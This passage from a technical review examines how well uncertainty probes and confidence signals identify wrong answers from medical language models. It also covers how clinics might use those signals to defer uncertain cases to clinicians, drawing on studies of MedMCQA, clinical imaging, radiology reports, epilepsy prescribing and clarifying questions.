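MedMCQA questions average only 14 words, while MedQA questions usually describe a patient at some length. To test whether this mattered, Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as patient descriptions without changing the answers. One original question was about what to do next for a bite mark on a forearm. In the rewritten version, a 28-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department two hours after a fight, and the examination reveals a ring of teeth marks. The rewriting quadrupled the average length, but the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for MedMCQA's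 original questions. Question format therefore can't explain much of the loss, although a test on 100 questions could miss a small effect.

Mishra and colleagues also argue that topic and style can't explain it, because the losses from both add up to 0.15 at most. With the stricter rule for choosing layers, however, the two losses add up to 0.19, not far below 0.21. By elimination, the team suggests that the cause is how MedMCQA's writers constructed the questions, with unusually tempting wrong options as the most plausible explanation.

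Another of their results weakens this explanation. When Claude rewrote the same 100 questions along with their answers, the AUROC rose to 0.727. The wrong answers still made the same medical claims, so they should have been just as tempting. Claude had also written the probe's training text, so the probe may have learned something about how Claude phrases right and wrong answers. The team mentions that the rewriting expanded MedMCQA's wrong answers, which could have given the probe a clue.

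Claude's phrasing can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe kept some of that accuracy on MMLU-medical, which Claude had not rewritten. The AUROC there was 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.72 for Llama-3-8B.

#### Questions from real patients

The team also tested the probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted on Reddit and doctors had answered. The AUROC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B, about the same as on the patient-style questions that Claude wrote. It fell to 0.61 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.54 for Gemma-2-2B, which may be no better than chance.

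Only the questions came from patients. Claude extracted a correct claim from each doctor's reply and made it wrong with a small edit, such as adding "not" or changing the drug. This controls for length and style, but a model's own mistakes in answering a patient could look quite different. The test gives some reason to think that a probe on a larger model can work on patients' language. It can't be used to choose a threshold, because nobody labelled answers that a model had given to these patients.

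### Why a raw score is not a probability

Mishra and colleagues' raw probe scores were badly calibrated, with an ECE that averaged 0.341 over the four models and four styles. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, reduced the average to 0.135. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, since each figure comes from only about 100 answers, and even a perfectly calibrated score would typically have an ECE close to 0.1 with a sample that small.

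Rescaling a probe's scores can't correct their order when the probe ranks a wrong answer above the right one. For one question about p-values, the probe on Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right one 0.003. Platt scaling changed the scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still in the wrong order. The same probe gave 0.000 to a correct answer stating that the drug bromocriptine was "not likely to be the causative agent". The team found several such cases, in which the word "not" seems to have lowered the score of a correct statement.

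For deferral, the most serious problem is that the best cut-off depends on how people write. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patient questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial questions. If a clinic set its cut-off at 0.64 and then opened the service to patients, the system would release many wrong answers that scored between 0.64 and 0.97. The exact cut-offs are noisy because many scores lie very close to 0 or 1, but they varied similarly for the other three models.

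The right threshold also depends on the overall error rate, and half the answers in these tests were wrong by design. Even if the probe worked equally well in a service where 90% of answers are right, an answer with a rescaled score of 0.8 would have about a 97% chance of being right. A clinic that read 0.8 as an 80% chance would send too many answers to its doctors.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports the same contrast between ranking and thresholds for probes that check other models' answers. On question answering in HaluEval, a dataset the probes were not trained on, they had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94, though differences in writing style can inflate scores on HaluEval. The default threshold of 0.5 worked much less well. Even without a change of dataset, the F1 score was 0.76 overall but 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, and the threshold suited the new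 dataset even less.

A clinic that reads a fixed number of answers a day can therefore keep using the probe as long as its AUROC stays high. But a clinic that releases every answer above a threshold has to use new labels to reset that threshold for each style of question. The cut-offs in conformal methods have to be reset in the same way.

### Weak models and weak signals

Doctors also ask questions about images, and a model may handle one kind of image much better than another. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight signals in twelve vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Eleven were open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, including two trained for medicine, and the twelfth was GPT-4.1-Mini. The 1,680 multiple-choice questions covered eight kinds of image, including MRI scans, X-rays and microscope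 slides of tissue, with 210 questions on each.

Three of the eight signals use token probabilities, and two use agreement between ten sampled answers. Another two use a separate model to turn the sampled answers into vectors and measure how far apart the vectors are. The last calculates entropy from the probabilities of the samples. None uses the vision-language models' own activations.

The models answered only 34% to 47% of the questions correctly. The probability of the chosen answer letter requires a single run and was among the best signals for ranking in eleven of the twelve models. But its AUROC was just 0.72 in the best case, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 0.64 for GPT-4.1-Mini, and it was often badly calibrated.

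The signals tended to be weakest where the models were least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its signals worked best there. On endoscopy and tissue slides its accuracy was 34% and 32%, and no signal had an AUROC much above 0.60. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and signal. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per kind of image, and a few were negative. Low accuracy doesn't always mean a poor signal. In Testoni and Calixto's text-only test, a signal had an AUROC of 0.87 for a model that got most questions wrong.

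Where accuracy and AUROC are both low, no threshold helps much. Suppose 68% of answers about tissue slides are wrong and the signal has an AUROC of 0.60. If a hospital released only the most confident fifth of the answers, about 57% of them would still be wrong, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. The hospital should send all of these questions to a pathologist. Choosing one threshold for all 1,680 questions would hide the problem, because the MRI questions would improve the average.

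### When the right answer is missing

A doctor's list of possible diagnoses may not include the right one. Fazla and colleagues simulated this by adding the option "None of the options is correct" to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points when they kept the right answer in the list, and by 12 to 33 points when the new option replaced it and became the correct choice.

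Most signals barely changed as errors became more common, whereas a useful signal would have shown more uncertainty. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 42% to about 10%, while its average uncertainty changed by between −2 and +5 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the signal. For Molmo-7B, the uncertainty based on the answer letter's probability fell by 28 points. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose sampled answers disagreed more often when the right answer was missing, which raised that measure of uncertainty by 11 points as accuracy fell by 16.

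This kind of failure is especially dangerous with a deferral threshold, because the share of answers sent to a doctor would stay the same and give no warning. If a hospital released the more confident half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to these altered questions, at least 80% of the released answers would be wrong, even if that half included every right answer.

Uncertainty on the original questions was more informative, since answers that were right at first were more likely to become wrong after the change if they had been uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter's probability predicted which right answers would fail with an AUROC of 0.80 when the extra option was added to the existing ones and 0.65 when it replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63. Across all models and signals, 12 of 96 combinations did about as badly as the baseline or worse when the right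 answer was missing.

Unsurprisingly, an answer with a narrow lead over the alternatives is easier to overturn. The result supports a stricter threshold than exam results alone would suggest, since answers with middling confidence may be right only while the options stay the same. But an AUROC of 0.65 is too low to identify the individual answers that will fail, and Fazla and colleagues don't recommend this use. A hospital could also ask each question a second time with the extra option and defer any answer that changes, though this would miss cases where the model makes the same wrong choice both times.

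### Familiar patterns and repeated errors

A question can mislead a model by resembling a more common case, even when the right answer is among its options. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* introduces 100 clinical questions of this kind. In one, a patient on a blood thinner has symptoms that would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but the question also states that the patient was born without a brain, so such a bleed is impossible. About half the questions include the option of gathering more information first.

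Five doctors answered 66% of the questions correctly on average. The four best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored between 48% and 52%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how accurate current models are.

The researchers also ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days so that the prompts weren't identical. DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently incorrect" on 40% of the 20 questions that most of the doctors missed, which the researchers defined as giving the right answer in at most 4 of the 15 runs. The wrong answers could differ between runs, so the model may have repeated a single wrong answer on fewer than 40% of the questions.

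A calibration set drawn from everyday practice will contain few patients whose symptoms suggest the wrong disease, so a threshold that meets its target on average could still let through most of the wrong answers about those patients.

#### Errors that don't vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They counted an error as repeated if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated errors can therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain. A detector that flags answers when agreement between samples falls below a threshold would then catch a smaller share of all errors.

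The table gives mean AUROCs over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on SciQ and on trivia questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on two models, trained on the other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |

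Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, so the probes' results are more informative. Training the probes on the other dataset lowered their AUROC by only 0.02 on errors that vary but by 0.06 on repeated ones. A hospital that tested a transferred probe on all errors together could miss much of this drop, because the errors that vary are easier to detect and would keep the average high. It should measure AUROC separately for answers on which all the samples agree, since a threshold on agreement would release those answers.

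Orgad and colleagues found a similar difference in trivia. They sampled 30 answers per question and trained probes to recognise each type of error. The probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that produced many different answers, and 0.59 to 0.67 for recognising questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

A second model can help because different models often repeat different errors. None of the models that Tan and colleagues compared with Qwen2.5-7B shared more than 29% of its repeated errors. The researchers ran the first model's answers through a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores. The last row of the table shows the results of this method. Large models from a different family helped the most. The method requires an extra run for every answer.

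### From one field to another

A developer who wants to avoid paying experts might train one detector on general questions and use it everywhere. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues tested this approach by running probes trained on one dataset on others. The ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and questions about gender bias. Most of the probes scored above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't trained on, which at first seemed encouraging.

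The team then subtracted the AUROC of a signal that needs no training, the lowest token score within the answer, and found that the probes had little advantage over it. The main exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The team's measure also made the probes look better than they would in practice, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, and a firm would need labels to know that it should reverse the score.

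In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) included law and finance in a similar test. Earlier research had found that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons, the individual units inside each layer, could predict hallucinations on trivia. Vaddi and Vaddi measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the size of its output weights, then trained a classifier that keeps only the most useful neurons. They did this for six fields in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions per field.

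Within a field the mean AUROC was 0.783, but in a different field it fell to 0.563.

| Trained on | Tested on law | Tested on finance |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Finance | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| General knowledge | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Some classifiers did worse than guessing when applied to a different kind of question. In one model, a classifier trained on finding flaws in computer code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. A system that used such a score to decide which answers to defer would tend to defer the right answers and release the wrong ones.

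Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields involve different neurons, and suggest that law and science share some because both require structured reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the classifiers transferred between law and science because both tasks were multiple choice. The legal task was to choose the correct holding of a case from a list, while the financial task was to label the tone of a sentence.

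The evidence for distinct groups of neurons is also fairly weak. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same field with a different random seed, the two sets of selected neurons overlapped by only 0.47 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some test sets had as few as 26 questions. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by less than a percentage point, so they seem to mark errors rather than cause them.

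The size of the failure matters more to a law firm or bank than its cause, because no threshold would make a detector with an AUROC of 0.56 useful. Staying within one field isn't enough to avoid the problem, since Wang's financial probes also lost accuracy when moved between two sets of questions about company filings.

### One general signal or many local ones

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. One interpretation is that models have a general signal of truth, which a probe detects less clearly as the questions become less familiar. The other is that a probe learns signals specific to a dataset or task that have little to do with truth in general.

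The small losses across specialties and the probes' partial success on patients' questions fit the first reading. The failure on MedMCQA and the transfers that scored below chance fit the second better, since a general signal that only weakened would approach 0.5 without falling below it.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and domain-specific truth signals exist side by side. They trained probes mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than most models studied in this debate. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, facts, logic or events in fiction, worked well on the others. But they did barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model gave a wrong answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a direction that works for all of them must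 exist, even though the probes trained on single datasets didn't find it.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe combines two independent cues, a general one that separates right from wrong answers by $g$ standard deviations and a local one that separates them by $\ell$. The best linear probe weights each cue by its separation. On the training data, the combined separation is

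$$d = \sqrt{g^2 + \ell^2}$$

If the local cue carries no information in a new dataset, it still adds noise, and the separation drops to

$$d' = \frac{g^2}{\sqrt{g^2 + \ell^2}}$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.95$, the probe's AUROC is 0.78 on the training data but 0.57 on the new data, only slightly better than guessing. If the local cue points the other way in the new data, the AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The general cue alone would score 0.64 in all three cases, so the differences come from the local cue.

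The layer a probe reads affects how much of each cue it picks up. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B were almost perfect on such statements but had an AUROC near zero on statements containing "not", because they had learned a cue that reverses under negation. Probes in the middle layers handled both. This could help explain the medical probe's mistake about bromocriptine, although that probe read a late layer.

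Poulis and colleagues also found that transfer became much worse when judging a statement took several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list are in Germany. This fits the trivia probe's failure on mathematical word problems.

Some methods try to remove the local cues. *When Answers Stray from Questions* describes a probe that first subtracts the part of the answer's activation vector that points in the same direction as the question's. The remainder should depend less on the subject of the question. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, this improved transfer by up to 21% over the best competing activation-based method. Training on more varied data may also help, as it did for Ying and colleagues. But their combined probe was trained on examples from every dataset they tested it on, so their result doesn't show that such a probe will work on a new kind of question.

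The evidence suggests that probes use a mixture of general and local signals, and that most of the probes tested so far rely heavily on the local ones. A hospital can't tell from its original test what AUROC a probe will have in a new clinic, but labelling about 50 wrong and 50 right answers from that clinic would be enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.78 from one of 0.56. If 10% of the model's answers are wrong, doctors would have to read about 500 to find 50 wrong ones. Those labels would only test how well the probe ranks answers, and certifying an error rate would still require the random checks described earlier.

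## Systems that pass uncertain cases to a clinician, tested on stored cases

Researchers usually test a deferral system on stored cases with known answers. They rank the cases by the uncertainty signal, set aside the most uncertain ones as if a clinician had taken them, and measure how often the model is right on the rest. This puts no patient at risk, and researchers can use the same data to calculate the result for any deferral threshold.

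CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), an earlier system for medical imaging, learns when to rely on an AI tool's reading of an image and when to defer to a clinician (Google DeepMind, 2023). In one hypothetical scenario based on a large set of UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than commonly used clinical workflows without missing any true positives.

### Guided deferral for radiology reports

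A language model can also give the clinician its reasons when it defers a case. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) built a system that does this as it reads radiologists' written reports and records which disorders are present. One report describes a narrowed opening and a compressed nerve at the base of the spine, but doesn't name the disorder, foraminal stenosis. The model writes one reason for the diagnosis and one against it, then gives a probability of 60%.

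The system has three scores for each question. The first is the stated probability $t$, here 0.60. For the second, the system averages the final layer's activations over all the tokens of the response, and a small neural network turns this average into another probability of the disorder, $\epsilon$. The third is the mean of the two. Any of these can serve as the probability $p$ in the deferral rule, which ranks cases by their distance from 0.5:

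$$\text{confidence} = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

A stated probability of 0.60 gives a confidence of 0.2. If the network's probability were 0.90, the mean of the two would be 0.75 and the confidence 0.5. The cases with the lowest confidence go to a human first, along with the model's reasons.

Unlike most of the probes described earlier, the neural network predicts whether the patient has the disorder, not whether the model's answer is wrong. It is effectively a second classifier that uses the language model's activations as it processes the report. Like the detectors for court decisions, it can therefore improve the results without detecting any sign of error.

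The system also depends on expert labels. The spine data consist of 100 reports on lumbar MRI scans, labelled for three kinds of stenosis at six levels of the spine, which gives 1,800 questions. Strong and colleagues used 30% of the questions to fine-tune the language model, 20% to train the classifier, 20% to choose settings and 30% as a test, so the system used 1,260 expert labels before the test began. The language model was Tulu V2, based on Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter version wrote the responses for fine-tuning. According to an earlier version of the paper (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024, *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*), the team rejected responses that contradicted the expert label and tried again, up to ten times.

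#### Results on spine reports

The team measured deferral by calculating the model's accuracy on the cases not deferred, for every possible share of deferred cases, and averaging the results. The table gives this average as an error rate.

| Score used to answer and to defer | Average error rate on the remaining cases | F1 with no deferral | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, 13B model before fine-tuning | 10.3% | 0.61 | 0.26 |
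| Stated probability, 70B model | 2.6% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Stated probability, 13B model after fine-tuning | 1.2% | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Activation classifier, 13B model after fine-tuning | 0.26% | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the two, 13B model after fine-tuning | 0.30% | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The activation classifier's average error rate was about one-fifth that of the same model's stated probability. Strong and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities alone are inadequate for deferral systems. But the classifier also had 360 labels to learn from, so a fairer comparison would include a classifier trained on the same labels and given only the report's text.

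The error rates are also less impressive than they look because about 95% of the labels are negative. A system that always answered "no stenosis" and deferred cases at random would have an average error rate of 5%, half that of the model before fine-tuning. If it deferred the patients with stenosis first, its average error rate would be 0.13%, lower than any in the table, even though it would never diagnose stenosis.

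The F1 scores are more informative, but they are also easy to misread. The precision, recall and F1 published for the model before fine-tuning are consistent with each other only if they are averages over two groups, probably the questions where stenosis is present and those where it is absent. If so, the mean score's recall of 0.91 is the average of nearly 100% where stenosis is absent and about 82% where it is present. The 540 test questions include roughly 27 cases of stenosis, so the system would have missed about five of them while answering 99% of all questions correctly.

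ECE has the same problem, because a constant score of 5% would bring it close to zero. Strong and colleagues recognise this and propose a modified ECE, in which 70% of each bin's weight depends on how many cases it contains and the other 30% is the same for every bin. This change raises the activation classifier's calibration error from 0.01 to 0.08.

#### Whether the test reports were new

Strong and colleagues say the split was random but not whether they kept all the questions about one report together. If they split the questions individually, about 98% of the test questions would share a report with at least one question used to train the classifier. The classifier could then learn to recognise a report on a badly affected spine and raise the probability for every level of that spine, which wouldn't help with a new patient.

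The size of the test set doesn't show whether the team split the data by question or by report, because the 540 questions could be all the questions from 30 reports. The description of the pilot study refers to the 30 most uncertain test questions as "30 medical reports". If each of those questions did come from a different report, the team probably split by question. With a test set drawn from only 30 reports, the 30 most uncertain questions would be unlikely to include exactly one from each. But the wording may be imprecise.

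The chest X-ray test is cleaner, with 1,500 reports used for development and 500 others, labelled by experts for ten findings, used for testing. The training labels came from CheXpert, a rule-based program, so this version needed experts only for the test. With the mean score, the 13-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.93 over all findings together, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. When each finding counts equally, the figures are 0.91, 0.93 and 0.90. The small model needs only about 6 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a hospital could run it without sending patient data elsewhere. However, the paper gives no deferral results for these reports, so we can't tell whether the system defers the right ones.

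#### The pilot study

Strong and colleagues also gave the 30 most uncertain spine questions, about 5% of the test set, to 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds who were not spine specialists. The participants first read about stenosis, the model's past accuracy and four worked examples. They then answered each question themselves. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its reasons and could change their answer; otherwise they moved on.

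Every participant was more accurate after seeing the guidance, and on average the guided participants did better than the model alone. Whether participants changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

It is unclear what caused the improvement. Each question had only two possible answers, so telling participants that the model disagreed also told them its answer, and the study had no group that was told of the disagreement without seeing the model's reasons. Participants also had no chance to reconsider when they and the model made the same mistake. They were not specialists, so they had more to gain from a hint than a spinal surgeon would. The pilot gives some evidence that people can use a model's reasons selectively, but it can't show how much a specialist would benefit.

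### When the condition is rare

Deferring the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5 can send the wrong patients to a clinician if a condition is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The model gives 30 of them, and ten healthy patients, a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. It gives the other 960 patients a probability below 0.05, and so misses the 20 among them who have the condition.

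The model is least confident about the 40 patients with the higher probabilities, so the system defers them first. The model's accuracy on the rest rises from 97.0% to 97.9%, but the doctor who reads the 40 cases only corrects ten false alarms. The doctor finds no new patient with the condition, because all 20 missed patients are among the cases that nobody reads.

Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, found a related failure with real intensive care data. They tested a range of models that identify a patient's conditions from one or several kinds of data. Deferring the uncertain predictions could substantially reduce performance on the rest, even for models that did well on standard measures. The models were often uncertain when right and certain when wrong, especially about conditions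 with few examples in the data. Averages over all conditions tended to hide this.

Their task is classification, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a model that answers questions in text. But Strong and colleagues' system also classifies, and its data are just as unbalanced, so a hospital using such a system should check how many patients with each condition remain among the released cases. If a condition affects one patient in 100, experts would have to label about 5,000 randomly chosen cases to find 50 patients who have it.

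### Choosing epilepsy drugs in Uganda

Deferral could be especially valuable where specialists are scarce. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes MANANA, a system that recommends drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda. The data come from two groups of patients at referral centres, with 1,040 visits by 332 patients in cohort A and 1,509 visits by 367 patients in cohort B. The model, gpt-oss-120b, reads notes from the current and earlier visits, then proposes three regimens, each containing one or more of ten drugs.

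Neurologists who reviewed an unadapted model's reasoning found that its errors reflected Western prescribing habits. MANANA corrects these errors without changing the model's weights. One copy of the model proposes regimens for a batch of visits, a second compares them with what the doctor prescribed and writes down possible lessons, and a third adds the lessons that recur across visits to the prompt. The process ran for 15 rounds on 50 patients from cohort A, and each round produced a new version of the prompt. The doctors' recorded prescriptions served as labels, so nobody had to judge the model's answers.

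#### Disagreement between prompts as a signal

Rajesh and colleagues kept the five versions of the prompt that did best on 20 further patients. For a new visit, each version proposes three regimens in order of preference. First place counts for 0.85, second for 0.11 and third for 0.04, values the team estimated from a small part of the training data. The confidence in a regimen $y$ is then

$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \sum_{j=1}^{3} \pi_j\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_{k,j} = y]$$

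where $\hat y_{k,j}$ is the regimen that version $k$ puts in place $j$, $\pi_j$ is the value of that place, and $w_k$ is the weight of the version, which depends on how well it did on the 20 patients. With equal weights, a drug that all five versions put first has a confidence of 0.85. If one version puts it second instead, the confidence drops to 0.70. A regimen can score above 0.85 only if a version lists it more than once, in which case the system adds the values.

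The signal is a form of self-consistency in which the samples come from different prompts. It works with any model, open or closed, but requires five runs per visit.

| Visits that the system keeps | Cohort A: deferred | Cohort A: agreement on the rest | Cohort B: deferred | Cohort B: agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 86% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Most confident quarter | 75% | 96% | 75% | 99% |
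| Confidence of at least 0.90 | 67% | 94% | 60% | 96% |
| Most confident half | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Confidence of at least 0.85 | 44% | 86% | 44% | 92% |
| All visits | 0% | 70% | 0% | 75% |

The system agrees with the doctor when its first choice exactly matches the doctor's prescription. In cohort B, it would disagree on about 250 of every 1,000 visits. Deferring the less certain half of visits would send about 225 of these disagreements to a specialist and leave 25 among the 500 visits released. The uncertainty signal is useful, and it worked on a cohort not used in training. The results for cohort A are weaker, with 50 disagreements among the 500 released.

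The visits with a confidence of at least 0.85 are roughly those where all five prompts ranked the same regimen first. The regimen ranked first still differed from the doctor's choice on 14% of these visits in cohort A and 8% in cohort B. The cohort A figure is close to the 13.4% of unanimous answers that were wrong in the experiment on US licensing questions, so varying the prompt doesn't seem to remove confident errors.

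The released cases are probably the simpler ones. For children on a single drug, the doctor's choice was among the system's three proposals on 87% to 97% of visits, depending on the cohort and the visit. For children on a combination of drugs, it was among them on only 31% to 73%. If the system passed half of the visits to a specialist, those visits would therefore take more than half of the time the specialist would need for all of them.

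Rajesh and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same held-out data that they used to measure agreement, and they describe the result as a retrospective score, not a rule ready for use. Agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that a prescription was best for the child, since doctors have to prescribe what is available and affordable. A regimen that differs from the doctor's may also be just as good. Although the abstract describes the confident half as cases the system could handle automatically, the paper's statement on responsible use requires a clinician to oversee every recommendation. A clinic could therefore use the signal to choose which cases go to a specialist, but another clinician would still have to check the rest.

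#### Passing cases to a larger model first

A clinic could try to save more of the specialist's time with a cascade, in which a small model passes its uncertain cases to a larger model and only the cases that remain uncertain go to a person. However, *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) for the finding that "cascading on the same signal buys little".

One likely reason is that when the small model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the case never reaches the larger model, however good that model is. In the experiment on licensing questions, a cascade based on agreement would have released all 100 unanimous errors at the first step. Checking a random sample of the confident answers with the larger model would at least show how common such errors are.

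### Letting the model choose

A developer can also ask the model whether to answer instead of using the signal. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had three models choose between diagnosing the patient, asking for one more piece of information, and passing the case to a clinician. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients in DDXPlus, a public dataset for diagnosis, by showing the models 25%, 50%, 75% and all of each patient's information. The prompt listed possible diagnoses but didn't include how much information was missing.

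| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra (without reasoning) | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models made different choices in 137 of the 200 cases. Switching models could therefore greatly change the share of a hospital's cases that reaches a clinician, even if its patients stay the same.

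Yang and Wu also examined Qwen's choices more closely. When Qwen asked for information, it chose one question from a list, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to diagnose or defer. For comparison, they ran the same 200 cases with only two options, diagnose or abstain.

| Outcome for Qwen, out of 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
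| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked when no information was left | – | 25 |
| Accuracy when it gave a diagnosis | 77% | 72% |

When Qwen could ask for more information, it gave 27 fewer right diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones overall. In the 50 cases where it already had all the information, its wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but in half of the cases it asked for information that didn't exist and never gave a diagnosis. When information was missing, its wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28.

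Qwen also gained little from choosing its own question. Yang and Wu repeated each of the 105 requests with a question drawn at random. Qwen diagnosed 68% of the patients after its own question and 57% after the random one, but its diagnoses were right about equally often (65% and 67%). The extra information seems to have made the model more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable. These estimates are rough because the patients are synthetic and each request had only one random comparison.

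#### Models that rarely abstain

Other studies, two of which Yang and Wu summarise, have found that medical models seldom abstain when given the option. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026), Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues found that current models often commit to an answer even when the prompt explicitly allows them to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be good at diagnosis without being good at abstaining. Tang and Chen interpret both studies as evidence that abstention is almost unrelated to accuracy.

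Gemini fits this description, as it deferred only three of the 200 cases, but Qwen initially declined to diagnose more than four fifths of them. The difference suggests that the tendency to abstain depends heavily on the model and the prompt, which makes it a poor way to control risk.

These findings are evidence against letting the model decide when to abstain, but weaker evidence against using a threshold on a numerical signal. Even if a model never abstains, a clinic can rank its answers by letter probability or a probe's score and send the least certain ones to its doctors, up to the number they have time to read.

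### Asking the patient to clarify

Some uncertain cases don't need a clinician, because the patient can supply the missing information. In one example, a user asks how to treat an itchy, red rash on one arm, which could have many causes. When the system asks for details, the user says that the rash appeared the day before, after they tried a new scented lotion, and that they have no fever or swelling. The model can then suggest treatment for a reaction to the lotion.

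The example comes from *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), in which Liu, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise vague questions. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. If its score is above 0.5, the system asks for clarification. The first question about the rash scored 0.82 and the clarified one 0.39.

Training required no expert labels. The team took clear questions from three sets of medical exam questions and had a language model such as GPT-4o make each one vague, for example by removing clinical details or replacing specific terms with general ones. They labeled the clear version 0 and the vague one 1. For the main results, they used 960 training examples and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

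The probe distinguished vague questions from clear ones with AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00. The strongest alternative Liu and colleagues tested, which prompts the model for a score, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.83. The probe still did substantially better than the alternatives when trained on only 64 examples.

The probe may score this high from so few examples because the two kinds of question differ in superficial ways. The rewritten questions have fewer details and come from one language model, so the probe could be learning their length or style. It transferred from one exam to another with AUROCs of 0.86 or more, but the same method produced the vague questions for every exam. Comparing the probe with a classifier that used only the length and words of each question would show how much the activations add.

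#### The effect on answers

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on answers by giving the models the vague versions of the test questions. Whenever the probe flagged a question, they replaced it with the original, as if the patient had supplied every missing detail. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on vague questions | Accuracy after clarification |
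|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% to 64% | 57% to 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% to 61% | 54% to 68% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 56% to 61% | 70% to 76% |
| BioMistral-7B | 36% to 46% | 41% to 58% |

The ranges cover the three exams. Every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would probably have done at least as well without a probe. The test therefore measures the value of the missing details. It doesn't show what share of ordinary patients' questions the system would send back for clarification, or how many of those requests would be unnecessary.

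Real patients may also not know which details matter. The clarified questions in the experiment contain exactly the details an exam writer considered necessary. In Yang and Wu's study, by contrast, Qwen received only one fact at a time, and its accuracy hardly changed. The benefit for patients is probably somewhere between these two results.

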